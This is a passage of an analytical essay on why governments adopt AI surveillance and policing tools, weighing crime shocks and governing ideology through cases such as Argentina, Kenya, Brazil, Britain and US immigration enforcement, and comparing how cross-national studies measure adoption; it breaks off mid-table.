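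Greitens treated the project as an example of push and pull working together, because the government wanted less crime and China was willing to lend the money. When she wrote, China Eximbank was expected to lend 19.11 billion of the 20.31 billion pesos, or 94%. The two sides eventually signed a smaller loan. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer's credit*, whose title transposes two digits, gives the amount as $275.9 million, or 70% of the $396.8 million contract. The smaller loan covered 16 local governments but not Davao, where Duterte had been mayor.

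The two sides signed the loan only in June 2021, two and a half years after the contract. Senators had objected that Huawei's equipment might expose the country to Chinese spying, and in January 2019 they put a clause in the budget bill that barred money for video surveillance from suppliers considered serious security risks (Aguinaldo, 2019). In May 2022 Epimaco Densing, an undersecretary at the interior department, announced that the department had dropped the project because the funding came too late for Duterte's term. He recommended the project to the incoming government of Ferdinand Marcos Jr., according to *DILG scraps P20 billion Safe Philippine project* (Tupas, 2022).

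Demand was not enough to get Safe Philippines built. The president and the interior department wanted the system, and most of Metro Manila's mayors agreed to it, but the government installed none of the planned network because the loan arrived late. A researcher who stopped collecting sources in 2019 would still record it as adoption, because a signed contract counts as documented acquisition. The Philippines would have been on most lists of adopters anyway, since Huawei had already begun a safe city project in Bonifacio, a business district of Metro Manila.

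### The Olympics, gang violence and the pandemic

France tested AI surveillance to prepare for a security threat it could foresee at the 2024 Paris Games. Paris won the Games in 2017, and a law enacted in May 2023 let police and transport operators test software that analyses live camera footage at large sporting, cultural and recreational events. The software looks for things like abandoned bags, crowd surges and people entering closed areas, and the law forbids it to use facial recognition. Trials began in spring 2024, before the Games opened in July.

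The law allowed the experiment to continue until the end of March 2025, more than six months after the Paralympics. An official evaluation committee found uneven results, with poor detection of abandoned objects, but Parliament voted to extend the experiment to 2027. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because legislators had attached it to an unrelated law on transport security, and the government then proposed it again in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The Games plausibly explain when France first allowed the software, but not why the government wanted to keep it through years without an Olympics in France. Officials could answer that crowds and terrorism are permanent concerns.

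Gang violence had killed people in Sweden for years before the government proposed a law to let police use live facial recognition against serious crime. Fatal shootings reached a record of more than 60 in 2022. The proposal came from Ulf Kristersson's coalition, which took office that October with the support of the Sweden Democrats, a radical-right party. But Sweden's data protection authority had already ruled in 2019, under a Social Democratic prime minister, that police could use facial recognition software to compare images of suspects with photographs they had stored.

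In both countries, police and local authorities were already using or acquiring AI tools when the shock or event occurred. Marseille had its predictive policing project and Valenciennes its Huawei cameras years before the Olympic law. The new threats led governments to permit more intrusive or more widespread uses. That would not change either country's "yes" in the AIGS Index. Such a legal change could lead to a purchase, but police might equally apply new software to cameras they already own.

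The pandemic created an emergency in nearly every country at once. Greitens, writing in April 2020, noted that democracies such as Taiwan and South Korea were using intensive contact tracing as readily as autocracies were. In China, local police could see information from new health apps, such as people's movements, almost immediately. She expected governments to find such tools hard to give up once they had proved useful for public health. Feldstein's index doesn't include contact tracing, so the pandemic would affect his count of adopters only where governments also bought facial recognition or another tool it covers. A shared emergency also does little to explain why some countries bought more than others.

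### Whether crime fell

If governments buy these tools to reduce crime, one might expect them to check that the tools work. Vendors offer plenty of figures. CSIS found a presentation in which Huawei claimed that violent crime in one city fell by 15%, emergency response times fell from 10 minutes to 4.5, and "citizen satisfaction" rose from 60.2% to 98.3%. Nobody can verify these figures because Huawei did not identify the city or the period. The contract for Safe Philippines also set a target of a 15% reduction in crime, which could be a coincidence or could have come from sales material.

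Kenyan police figures do not support Huawei's claim of a 46% fall in crime, and by 2017 reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before Huawei's system was installed, according to CSIS. An executive at Huawei Kenya conceded that the system cannot address causes of crime such as unemployment, drug use and poor lighting, though he said it helps with prevention and response (quoted in Jili, *A Technological Fix*).

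The police figures don't prove that the cameras failed. A system that connects 195 police stations could lead officers to record crimes they previously missed, and the 2017 presidential election was disputed and violent. To measure the cameras' effect, we would need to compare similar neighbourhoods with and without them.

If governments buy policing tools after a surge in crime, a simple before-and-after comparison will overstate the tools' effect. Suppose a city that usually has 1,000 robberies a year has 1,300 in a bad year. The mayor buys a command centre, and the next year robberies return to 1,000. The vendor can truthfully report a fall of 23%, even if the command centre did nothing. Such figures are therefore less reliable the more that surges in crime drive purchases.

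The best evidence that cameras reduce crime comes from China. In *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities with rising crime may install more cameras, which would make cameras look useless or even harmful. To avoid this problem, the economists estimated the cameras' effect using only the variation in camera numbers linked to how many camera manufacturers each city already had. Cities with local manufacturers tend to install more cameras for reasons that need not involve crime.

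The study found that crime fell significantly faster in cities with denser camera networks, especially crime in public view. It estimated the cost of preventing one crime at about $5,922. Kenya's $165 million system would have to prevent about 28,000 crimes to match that figure, although part of the money paid for radios and internet connections.

The method works only if local camera manufacturers affect crime solely through cameras. Cities with an electronics industry may also have had faster-growing wages or better-funded police, either of which could reduce crime. Even if the estimate is right, it covers the effect of camera density, not of the AI that analyses the footage. It also may not apply to countries whose police have fewer officers to send when a camera detects something. Greitens, in *Assessing the Global Impact of Chinese Surveillance Technology*, wrote that little is known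 about whether Chinese surveillance platforms improve public safety in the countries that import them.

Officials may still have a good reason to buy surveillance tools. Feng and colleagues found that people in cities with more surveillance felt safer and were more satisfied with the government. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* likewise links higher Chinese spending on cameras between 2013 and 2017 to residents feeling safer. That could satisfy a mayor who wants voters to feel safe, or a party secretary who wants a quiet city, even if the number of robberies stayed the same.

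### Threats without purchases, and threats as pretexts

Many governments that face serious violence do not buy AI surveillance tools. In 2019 Feldstein found AI surveillance in fewer than a quarter of sub-Saharan African countries, though the region has several of the world's deadliest insurgencies. Mauritius bought thousands of cameras despite having little serious crime. A threat probably matters most where a government can pay for a system or someone else will, which is why Kenya's terms with Safaricom and the late Philippine loan made so much difference.

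The four cases cannot show how often threats lead to purchases, because all four governments at least tried to adopt something. A fair test would list attacks and crime waves regardless of how governments responded, then compare purchases in the following years with those of similar countries that had no such shock. Greitens's correlation comes closer to this, but high crime usually persists, so the correlation shows little about timing. The timing is clearest in Kenya, where the attack may explain the speed and method of the 2014 purchase, but the government had wanted such a system before the attack.

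A government that fears criminals and one that fears its opponents will also give much the same public explanation for buying surveillance tools. In Kenya, for example, Interior Cabinet Secretary Kipchumba Murkomen announced a facial recognition system for six cities on 24 June 2026, the day before the anniversary of major anti-government protests. The system would cost 22 to 25 billion shillings. Capital FM's *Govt Plans Sh25bn Facial Recognition System to Track Protest “Goons”* (2026) reported that procurement was in its final stages and that Murkomen expected deployment within three to six months. He said that politicians hire "goons" to loot shops and destroy property during demonstrations, and that police are often too outnumbered to confront them.

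Shopkeepers have good reason to want looters caught. But the system would connect cameras to national identity databases, so police could also use it to identify peaceful protesters. Beraja and colleagues count this kind of threat as political unrest, so the purchase would support both their explanation and Greitens's. Evidence about the watchlists and whom police arrest after a match would distinguish the two motives better than a minister's announcement of the contract.

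## The case that the ideology of those in office matters

If ideology matters, then between two countries with the same institutions, income and crime rate, a law-and-order government should adopt AI surveillance sooner, and a libertarian one later or never. A party that campaigns on crime has promised visible results, and it usually appoints a security minister who shares its views. Libertarians see the state as the main threat to liberty, and they object to paying taxes for the surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong. Kenya is an exception if this explanation is right. Its officials wanted a police camera network under two successive presidents, so the change of government in 2013 would not have helped predict the purchase.

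No published cross-national study appears to have tested whether a governing party's ideology predicts its adoption of AI policing and surveillance tools. Feldstein, Beraja and colleagues, and Carter and Carter all sorted countries by their institutions instead. Researchers could match Herre's list of leaders to Feldstein's list of adopters, but that would test only economic ideology. The Chapel Hill survey has ratings on crime and civil liberties, but they cover little beyond Europe.

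Such a study would also have few cases to work with. Feldstein's list gained 22 countries between 2019 and 2022, out of 101 that were not on it in 2019. If law-and-order parties governed half of those 101, they would need to adopt at about twice the rate of the others before anyone could be confident of a difference. About 15 of the new adopters would have to come from the law-and-order half and 7 from the other (30% against 14%) for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Until someone does such a study, the evidence consists of individual cases.

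### Argentina's libertarian president

Javier Milei became president of Argentina in December 2023. *Bases de Acción Política y Plataforma Electoral Nacional* (2023), the election platform of his alliance, La Libertad Avanza, opens by defining liberalism as unrestricted respect for other people's life projects, based on the non-aggression principle, which forbids anyone to initiate force against other people or their property. *Javier Milei's Ideology and Policy*, published by the German research institute SWP, describes him as a proponent of anarcho-capitalism, a school founded by the American economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted markets to replace the state entirely. If libertarian beliefs stop governments from buying surveillance tools, they should have stopped Milei's government.

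But according to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), the platform also proposed databases linked to facial recognition, and its security agenda had 47 items, far more than its sections on health or economic reform. Anyone who had read the whole platform, not just its opening, would have expected the government to buy these tools.

On 29 July 2024 the government published a resolution that created the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, known by its Spanish initials UIAAS. Its stated aim is to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime using AI. Its tasks include:

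- monitoring open social media, applications and websites
- facial recognition and real-time analysis of images from cameras and drones
- predicting crimes from historical data with machine learning
- spotting suspicious financial transactions
- sharing information between the federal police and security forces

Of the unit's tasks, analyzing social media has the most obvious political use. Argentina's Ministry of Security (2024) wrote that the unit should do so to detect potential threats, follow the movements of criminal groups or foresee disturbances ("prever disturbios"). Police could read "disturbances" to mean looting, a football riot or a demonstration.

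### The legal basis

Patricia Bullrich, then security minister, created the unit by ministerial resolution, without a vote in Congress. She required it to follow the ministry's "cyber-patrolling" protocol of May 2024, which lets federal forces search open online sources for evidence of crime. The unit belongs to the ministry's cybercrime directorate, and officers from the federal police and security forces staff it. Amnesty International found no provision for outside oversight or for assessing its effects on human rights.

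The government made most of the related changes by decree too. A June 2025 decree, issued under special powers that Congress had granted the president in 2024, let the Federal Police monitor open social media without a judge's permission. An emergency decree in December 2025 created a cyber-intelligence agency, made secrecy the rule for intelligence work and allowed intelligence agents to apprehend people in some circumstances.

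The ministry has set some limits, also by resolution. In July 2026 it kept a ban on monitoring minors' posts and sensitive personal data without a court order, but added exceptions for threats to life, crimes in progress and signs of a planned attack on a school or other public place, according to El Litoral's *Ciberseguridad* (2026). A minister can change such limits far more easily than those Congress has written into law.

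### What the ministry has built

Two years after the announcement, there was little evidence that the unit was doing much. In June 2025 the ministry told Amnesty International that it was still drafting the unit's internal rules. In February 2026 it replied that four of the five federal forces "have no active systems or records relating to UIAAS". Amnesty International also found no detailed information on any purchase of crime prediction software. A researcher who counted the 2024 announcement as adoption would therefore credit Argentina with a predictive system it may never have acquired.

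The ministry did buy other tools, however, and its cybercrime directorate took part in the two software purchases.

| Purchase by the national ministry | Date | Price (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 69 drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI | August–September 2024 | 551,685 |
| Credit records service from the Argentine company NOSIS | November 2024 | 17,864 |
| Licence for Maltego, which gathers and links data from social media and other open sources | October 2025 | 239,013 |
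| Licence for the American facial recognition service Clearview AI | October 2025 | 33,500 |
| 11 ground stations for tethered drones | December 2025 | 391,325 |
| Total | | 1,233,387 |

These purchases count as adoption because Clearview compares a photograph with more than 70 billion images from the internet, and the drones can automatically track people and vehicles. But drones and their ground stations account for three-quarters of the money and Clearview for less than 3%. Kenya's contract with Safaricom cost more than 130 times as much as everything in the table. The ministry's purchases show that a libertarian government will buy AI surveillance, but not that it wants much of it.

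Argentina's use of facial recognition also predates the Clearview licence. In June 2025 the ministry said that Federal Police specialists already used it on evidence from court investigations, not on live street cameras. In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires, under a centre-right administration, had begun comparing live video with a list of fugitives, but a court case halted that system in 2022. The system would have been enough for a "yes" in the AIGS Index four years before Milei's election, so an index of that kind would show no effect of his presidency.

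The evidence that police have used the drones at protests is clearer. Bullrich said in September 2025 that they were for criminal investigations, not demonstrations, but Amnesty International found news footage from March that year in which federal police flew one at a protest outside Congress. In a police video from February 2026, officers explained that the drones' zoom helps them identify people later by facial recognition.

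### How the government squares this with libertarianism

Milei can answer the charge of inconsistency because he also calls himself a minarchist, according to The Rio Times. He would keep a minimal state with soldiers, police and judges to protect life and property. On this view, a robber has already broken the non-aggression principle, so the state may use force to stop him. A minarchist government can close ministries and buy police software without contradicting itself, because minarchists count policing among the few jobs a state should do. A minarchist might also defend the drones at protests by arguing that people who block a road violate other people's freedom to travel.

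His officials mostly made a more practical case. Santiago González Bellengeri, the ministry's director of cybercrime, told La Nación that the aim was to improve existing procedures with AI (*Cómo funcionará la plataforma de ciberpatrullaje que anunció Patricia Bullrich*, 2024). Bullrich promised faster and more precise responses to threats, and cited the United States, China, India and Israel as countries that use AI in security. China is a closed autocracy and the United States is a democracy with a strong libertarian tradition, so she was appealing to common practice rather than shared ideology.

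AI may suit a government that wants fewer employees. *From Democracies to Autocracies* points out that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. A Clearview licence costs less than a police officer's salary in many countries. That may help explain why the government could cut social spending while raising the security ministry's 2025 budget by 29%. *El Leviatán digital argentino* treats cuts to the welfare state and the growth of digital surveillance as parts of a single project.

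### The libertarian objection

Some of Milei's sharpest critics share his principles. The Mises Institute's *Javier Milei expands Argentina's surveillance state* criticised him for strengthening the spy agencies, giving them more power to spy on Argentines and expanding state secrecy. The institute promotes the Austrian economics of Mises and Rothbard, which Milei admires, so its criticism can't be put down to a left-wing dislike of his economic policies.

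The disagreement is about who has to be watched to catch an aggressor. When police search for one suspect after a robbery, they use force only against someone they have reason to suspect. A system that scans a crowd or reads everyone's posts examines mostly innocent people. *Will Milei's AI Policing Plan Become a Tool for Social Control?*, an article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes the fugitive system in Buenos Aires. Argentina had about 40,000 fugitives, but the city requested personal data on almost 10 million people, about 250 for each fugitive. The judge in the case, Andrés Gallardo, said that the government could never explain why. The system also led to several wrongful arrests.

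The ministry's rule limiting facial recognition to use after a crime only partly meets this objection, because Clearview works by storing images of people's faces without their consent. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined the company for this.

Milei's defence also depends on the state looking only for aggressors. In May 2025 the newspaper La Nación reported on a leaked intelligence plan that targeted people who "manipulate public opinion" or "erode confidence" in the government's policies, according to MercoPress (2025). The government denied that its intelligence service would target critics, the Buenos Aires Times reported. No libertarian definition of aggression includes criticising an economic policy, so minarchism can't justify the plan if the report was accurate.

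Some of the criticism goes further than the evidence. Murano (2026), in *Con la economía estallada, el gobierno acelera el ciberespionaje*, linked the government's new surveillance powers to the support of Peter Thiel, co-founder of the American data company Palantir, who predicted that Milei would win re-election. Thiel's support doesn't show that the government bought anything from Palantir, and none of the purchases in the table came from the company. Murano also argued that a cybercrime programme the government launched that September opens the door to AI in crime prevention. La Capital's *El Gobierno creó un programa para implementar el Régimen Penal Juvenil* (2026) reported that the justice ministry created the programme, so more than one ministry is now involved in AI policing in Argentina.

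### Whose ideology counts

Bullrich, who signed the 2024 resolution, had been security minister under the conservative president Mauricio Macri and was not a libertarian. She ran against Milei in 2023 on a law-and-order platform before backing him in the second round. Under Macri, her ministry issued Argentina's first protocol for police monitoring of open online sources in 2018 and adopted a federal plan against cybercrime the following year.

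The history of that protocol is a small test of ideology within one country. Alberto Fernández, a centre-left Peronist, replaced the right-wing Macri government's version with his own in 2020, during the pandemic, and his government repealed it in 2022. Argentina then had no such protocol until Bullrich, serving in another right-wing government, issued one in May 2024. This history fits the law-and-order prediction slightly better than the view that ideology is irrelevant, but the pandemic explains the 2020 version at least as well.

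We also can't assume that Argentina would have bought less surveillance technology under Sergio Massa, the Peronist who lost to Milei in the second round. Massa had built his reputation as mayor of Tigre, near Buenos Aires, partly on a large network of police cameras. If security was going to be a priority whoever won, knowing that the winner was a libertarian would have made a prediction of these purchases less accurate.

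### Left and right in Ecuador and Brazil

Elsewhere in Latin America, governments on both the economic left and right have bought similar systems. Comparing them is useful because the public in these countries is very concerned about crime, so the governments' motives differ less.

| | ECU 911, Ecuador | Facial recognition in Bahia, Brazil | Smart Sampa, city of São Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|
| In office at the start | Rafael Correa, left | Rui Costa, Workers' Party, left | Ricardo Nunes, centre-right |
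| Start | 2011–2012 | December 2018 | 2023 |
| Vendor | CEIEC and Huawei, both Chinese | Huawei; later the Brazilian companies Oi and Avantia | A consortium of Brazilian companies |
| Stated purpose | Emergency response and crime | Finding people wanted for arrest | Finding fugitives and missing people, preventing crime |
| Scale | About 4,300 cameras and 16 centres by 2019 | R$665 million contract in 2021 to cover more than 70 towns | Up to 20,000 cameras at about R$10 million a month |

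Correa was one of the most prominent figures on the Latin American left and described his programme as socialism for the twenty-first century. His government built ECU 911, a national network of command centres that combined emergency calls with cameras. The New York Times reported in 2019 that police operators steered the cameras by joystick, so much of the surveillance relied on people rather than AI. It also reported that the footage went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of intimidating Correa's opponents. All of Correa's successors, including Guillermo Lasso, a conservative former banker, kept the system running. The ideology of the government that built ECU 911 was therefore a poor guide to who would later control it.

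Brazil allows a closer comparison because Bahia and São Paulo share a federal constitution and federal laws. Bahia's state police made their first well-known facial recognition arrest at Salvador's 2019 carnival, catching a murder suspect. The state had started using the technology before the right-wing president Jair Bolsonaro took office, so it wasn't responding to his government's offer of federal money for such systems. The Workers' Party has governed Bahia since 2007, and it expanded the camera network after the pilot.

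São Paulo's first tender for Smart Sampa, in 2022, proposed identifying suspicious people by features including skin colour, and detecting "vagrancy". The city removed the wording after protests. A judge suspended the revised tender over the risk of racial discrimination, but a higher court let it continue. Mayor Nunes made the system central to his tough-on-crime image, and the city displayed a running count of the resulting arrests.

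Bahia and São Paulo bought much the same system and justified it in nearly the same way. A left-wing government might differ in whom it ends up watching, but both governments said their targets were people wanted by the courts. Both also face the same problem with errors, because the people police stop after a false match in Brazil are disproportionately likely to be Black. These similarities are evidence against economic ideology as a predictor, but much weaker evidence against attitudes to crime, since a left-wing governor can be as committed to tough policing as a centre-right mayor.

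### El Salvador

President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador shows how hard leaders are to classify. He was mayor of San Salvador for the left-wing FMLN, won the presidency in 2019 as the candidate of a right-wing party, and has since governed through a party of his own. A researcher using party labels could classify him as left, right or neither, depending on the year.

His record on crime is much easier to classify. His Territorial Control Plan included a $109 million loan for equipment such as surveillance cameras and drones. When legislators hesitated to approve the loan in February 2020, he entered the chamber with armed soldiers to pressure them. The government has kept much of the plan secret, so it is difficult to identify the vendors or the number of cameras.

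Yet AI has not been central to his crackdown on gangs. Under a state of emergency that began in March 2022, police and soldiers have detained more than 80,000 people, mostly through street arrests, anonymous tips and judgements about tattoos and neighbourhoods. The harshest law-and-order government in the region relied mainly on soldiers and prisons, which suggests that AI surveillance is only one of several things such a government might spend money on. Where police can arrest people without much evidence, software that finds evidence may be of little use to them.

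### Britain under Conservative and Labour governments

Live facial recognition began in Britain under one party and continued under another, so researchers can compare its use in the same country before and after an election.

The Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition to look for wanted people at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, and South Wales Police began using it the following year with Home Office money. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The Conservative government passed no dedicated law in response. In October 2023 its policing minister, Chris Philp, urged forces to double their facial recognition searches of stored images.

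Labour expanded police use of live facial recognition after winning the July 2024 election. It sent ten more vans equipped with the technology to seven police forces in August 2025, and promised in January 2026 to raise the national total to 50. It justified the vans much as the Conservatives had, by pointing to dangerous offenders whom police might otherwise miss.

The growth started before the election, however. The Guardian reported that British police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, and the Conservatives governed for half of 2024. If the number was already doubling, more growth under Labour would not show that Labour was keener on the technology. The software had also become more accurate, and police chiefs, not ministers, decide when to use it. London's police, who used the cameras most, answer partly to the city's mayor,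 a post Labour has held since 2016, so they were not under solely Conservative oversight before the election.

Labour did differ in its approach to the law. It opened a consultation in December 2025, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) set out the result in November 2026. The government intends to pass a statute that gives police and other public bodies specific powers and duties, and to create an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. Ministers present the law both as a safeguard and as a way to support the adoption of new tools. It could easily lead to more facial recognition, since police chiefs who worried about legal challenges would know what they were allowed to do.

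The government has also widened the purpose of live facial recognition. In October 2026, *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reported on official documents that describe its use for administrative immigration enforcement, which may involve no crime, such as when someone has overstayed a visa. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that mistakes in immigration records could lead officers to stop people who have every right to be there. Many voters would expect this policy from a right-wing government, so a prediction based on the parties' traditional positions would have picked the wrong party.

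### American immigration enforcement under Trump and Biden

Immigration policy has changed more sharply in the United States than in Britain, so any effect of ideology should be easier to see in what US agencies buy. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports migrants, signed its first contract with Clearview AI in August 2020, under Donald Trump, for about $224,000. It signed larger ones under Joe Biden, and another worth about $3.75 million in September 2025, after Trump returned to office. The stated purposes of the 2025 contract included finding people who had sexually abused children or assaulted officers.

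ICE has used Palantir's case management software for even longer, since 2014, when Barack Obama was president. The Biden administration renewed the contract in 2022 for up to $95.9 million. In April 2025 the Trump administration added about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officers choose whom to deport and track whether people have left the country. Because all three administrations bought from Palantir, a yes-or-no record of adoption would show no change when the presidency changed parties.

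The Biden administration also built AI into immigration procedures that it regarded as humane. From January 2023, asylum seekers in Mexico booked appointments at the border through CBP One, a mobile app that checked their faces with facial recognition. Trump cancelled the appointments on his first day back in office, and his administration relaunched the app as CBP Home, which migrants can use to report that they are leaving.

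Where officers pointed the cameras, and under what rules, changed more. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security issued a directive that required testing of facial recognition for bias and gave US citizens a right to opt out in many situations outside law enforcement. Journalists reported in early 2025 that the directive had disappeared from the department's website. In June 2025, 404 Media reported that ICE officers had a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which lets them photograph people in the street and compare their faces with about 200 million government images. NEC, the company behind Britain's first live systems, supplied the matching software. Officers have used the app on people who turned out to be citizens.

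In July 2025 a Republican Congress gave ICE about $75 billion to spend over several years, far more than its usual budget. An agency with that much money would buy more of almost everything, so a rise in AI contracts may not mean that the administration favours AI over other tools. But the money resulted from the governing party's priorities, so controlling for the agency's budget would remove part of the effect of ideology.

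### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Milei's purchases show that libertarians in power do not always refuse AI surveillance, and Correa's show that its buyers are not all on the right. But governments with different ideologies could still buy it at different rates. Suppose that in five years 20 of 50 law-and-order governments buy a new system, but only 10 of 50 others do. The law-and-order governments are twice as likely to buy, even though a writer could cite ten purchases by the others.

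The way these cases came to attention makes the problem worse. If ideology made no difference, a government like Milei's might have a 50% chance of buying AI policing tools. If libertarians bought them half as often, the chance would be 25%. Learning that a randomly chosen libertarian government had bought them would then favour the first theory by two to one. But journalists and campaigners wrote about Argentina because a libertarian president had announced an AI policing unit. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) called the expansion of the state's coercive functions under a president elected to shrink the state a "governing paradox". A libertarian government that quietly declined to buy would have attracted no such article, so the fact that the known example is an adopter favours neither theory.

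The cases are more useful for deciding what to measure. Economic ideology looks like a poor predictor of adoption, since socialist and free-market governments both bought these tools, and the person in charge of security may matter more than the president. Changes of governing party in Britain and the United States altered the rules and the people targeted, even where the vendors stayed the same.

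A fair test would use the same design as one for attacks and crime waves, but start from changes of government and classify each new government by its position on crime and civil liberties. Law-and-order governments are common enough to make this worthwhile. Self-described libertarian presidents are so rare that, even in a complete count, Milei and very few others would be the only cases for testing the libertarian half of the prediction.

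## Why studies of overlapping data disagree

Researchers who disagree about regime type often use some of the same data. Beraja and colleagues took most of their deals from companies in Feldstein's sources, and Unver and Ertan used his data alongside two other datasets. But Feldstein and both teams counted different things and compared buyers with different baselines, so most of their differing findings can be true at once.

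Three more studies differ widely in design. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) lists governments that had bought spyware, or tools that copy data from seized phones, from commercial vendors. Comparitech, a research service, scored how extensively the 100 most populous countries use facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Comparitech facial recognition report highlights growing, variable global market*. *Emerging Laws and Norms for AI Facial Recognition Technology* (Russell, 2024) compares the laws of 19 countries and the European Union.

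| Study | Unit | Outcome | Years | Compared with | Controls | Answer on regime type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldstein, both editions | Country (176, then 179) | Any documented AI surveillance tool | Mostly 2017–2022 | Other regime types | None | Democracies slightly ahead |
| Beraja and colleagues, all sellers | Pair of seller and buyer | At least one recorded deal | 2008–2021 | Trade in other frontier technologies | Size of both economies, distance | Autocracies and weak democracies ahead, relative to their other trade |
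| Beraja and colleagues, China only | Buying country | At least one deal with a Chinese seller | 2008–2021 | China's other frontier exports | Size of the buyer's economy, distance | Sales lean towards autocracies and weak democracies |
| Unver and Ertan | Importing country | AI products from the United States or China | Varies by dataset | Other buyers | Include income per person and military spending | Matters for American exports, not Chinese ones |
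| Greitens | Country | Chinese platform with a command centre | 2008–2019 | Countries without one | Unpublished | Little correlation with democracy |
| CSIS | Agreement (73) | Huawei safe city agreement | Up to 2019 | Freedom ratings of all countries | None | Partly Free countries overrepresented |
| Carter and Carter | Country and year | Value of Huawei projects | 2000–2017 | Other countries | Population, income, Chinese aid and others | No link after controls |
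| Feldstein and Kot | Country (74 listed) | Purchase of spyware or phone-extraction tools | 2011–2023 | Other regime types | None | Autocracies ahead |
| Comparitech | Country (100) | Score for extent of facial recognition | About 2021 | Other countries in the ranking | None | China highest, poor and war-torn countries lowest |
| Russell | Country (19) and the EU | Facial recognition laws | Since 2016 | Countries of varied regime, region and size | None | Laws vary among both democracies and autocracies |

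No study in the table measures purchases of AI surveillance tools from all sellers while holding income per person constant. We would need such a study to learn whether knowing a government's politics improves a prediction that already accounts for income.

The samples differ too. Beraja and colleagues ran most of their calculations on the 100 largest economies, 48% of which are mature democracies, compared with 37% of the countries in their full dataset. We can therefore learn little from their results about small, poor autocracies, which Feldstein includes.

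### Presence or quantity

Suppose that eight of ten democracies own one surveillance system each, and that six of ten autocracies own five each. Democracies are more likely to own a system (80% to 60%), but autocracies own more systems on average (3 to 0.8). Two studies of these twenty countries could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, if they used different measures.

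Real purchases vary at least as much. Feldstein and Kot report that Estonia made a $30 million down payment on Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Chile's investigative police paid €2.2 million for a rival product. In a yes-or-no count, each purchase counts as one "yes".

The trade record has the opposite problem. Almost all of the 100 largest economies have imported surveillance AI, so a yes-or-no measure shows little difference between countries, while a few very active buyers can distort the average number of deals. Mature democracies made an average of 18.2 deals, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely countries vary) of 32.3. For autocracies and weak democracies, the average and standard deviation are both 8.5. If four of the 48 mature democracies had made 125 deals each and the other 44 had made 8.5 each, the average would be 18.2 and the standard deviation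 about 32, almost exactly as published. The real distribution is surely less neat, but the published averages are compatible with the typical mature democracy buying no more than the typical autocracy.

The choice of measure matters less for Chinese sales. China's lean towards autocracies and weak democracies is 2.2 times its standard error when Beraja and colleagues record only whether a trade link exists, and 2.3 times when they count the deals.

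Comparitech tried to measure how much governments use the technology. It scored each country from 0 to 5 in areas such as policing, airports, schools and public transport, with 0 for invasive use and 5 for either a ban or no evidence of use. A country could therefore get the same score whether its parliament had refused the technology, it was too poor to buy it, or it hid its use well.

Even open countries can be hard to score. Biometric Update reports that Belgium was the only country to have banned facial recognition, although its police could use it under tight rules. Russell describes a much narrower 2018 ban that covers only private, non-police use, and found no law governing use by the state. If sources disagree about Belgium, a scale of intensity for a closed country like Turkmenistan would be mostly guesswork. This is a good reason for Feldstein's yes-or-no coding, even though that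 coding hides differences that matter.

### Imports or all adoption

Police in two countries might each acquire ten systems, with one country buying eight from its own strong AI industry and the other importing all ten. Trade data would then show two deals for the first country and ten for the second, though their governments wanted the tools equally.

Countries with large surveillance industries include China, the United States, Israel, France, Germany and Japan. Most of them are democracies, so counting home purchases would probably make democracies look more likely to adopt these tools in a yes-or-no comparison. In a comparison of the number of deals, however, China alone could outweigh the rest. If ten of the 48 mature democracies had each made 50 deals at home and China had made 2,000, the average for mature democracies would rise from 18 to about 29, and the average for autocracies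 and weak democracies would rise from 8.5 to 47. Autocracies would then appear to buy far more, almost entirely because of China.

Feldstein's index avoids this problem because it includes domestic purchases and gives China a single "yes". It is therefore suitable for counting the governments that have the tools, but not the people who live under those governments, since China has more than a billion inhabitants.

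Sales to private companies may also distort the comparison, because the trade record includes them and the index does not, but the effect is probably small. If 60% of deals in mature democracies and 20% in other countries were private, government purchases would average 7.3 and 6.8, and the gap between the groups would nearly disappear. But smart city deals, in which governments are explicitly the buyers, make up 81% of the deals in mature democracies (14.7 of 18.2) and 75% of those elsewhere (6.4 of 8.5). At most about a fifth of the deals in mature democracies could therefore be private, which is far too few to explain why these countries made twice as many deals as the others.

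### Absolute or relative adoption

Researchers also have to choose a baseline. In the invented example below, a rich democracy and a poorer, larger autocracy both import surveillance AI.

| | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 50 million |
| Imports of advanced technology | $500 million | $100 million |
| Of which surveillance AI | $10 million | $5 million |
| Surveillance AI per person | $1.00 | $0.10 |
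| Surveillance AI as a share of advanced imports | 2% | 5% |

The democracy spends twice as much on surveillance AI in total and ten times as much per person, but surveillance AI's share of advanced imports is two and a half times as large in the autocracy. We would use the totals to find out where vendors earn their money, and the shares to find out which government gives surveillance a higher priority.

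Feldstein and Beraja et al. seem to conflict mostly because they made different comparisons. Feldstein compared unadjusted adoption rates, while Beraja et al. compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced goods.

Neither baseline is ideal for predicting purchases. An unadjusted comparison doesn't account for democracies' greater wealth. A comparison with steam turbines and radioactive materials depends on a country's need for those goods, which has little to do with its police. Comparing countries with similar populations and average incomes would avoid both problems.

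### One seller or all sellers

A study of one seller can find a strong link with regime type even when regime type makes no difference to adoption overall. For example, if 50 democracies and 50 autocracies adopt these tools at the same rate, but the autocracies buy mostly from China and the democracies mostly from companies elsewhere, a study of Chinese sales alone would find a strong link with autocracy.

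| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from China | 20 (40%) | 30 (60%) |
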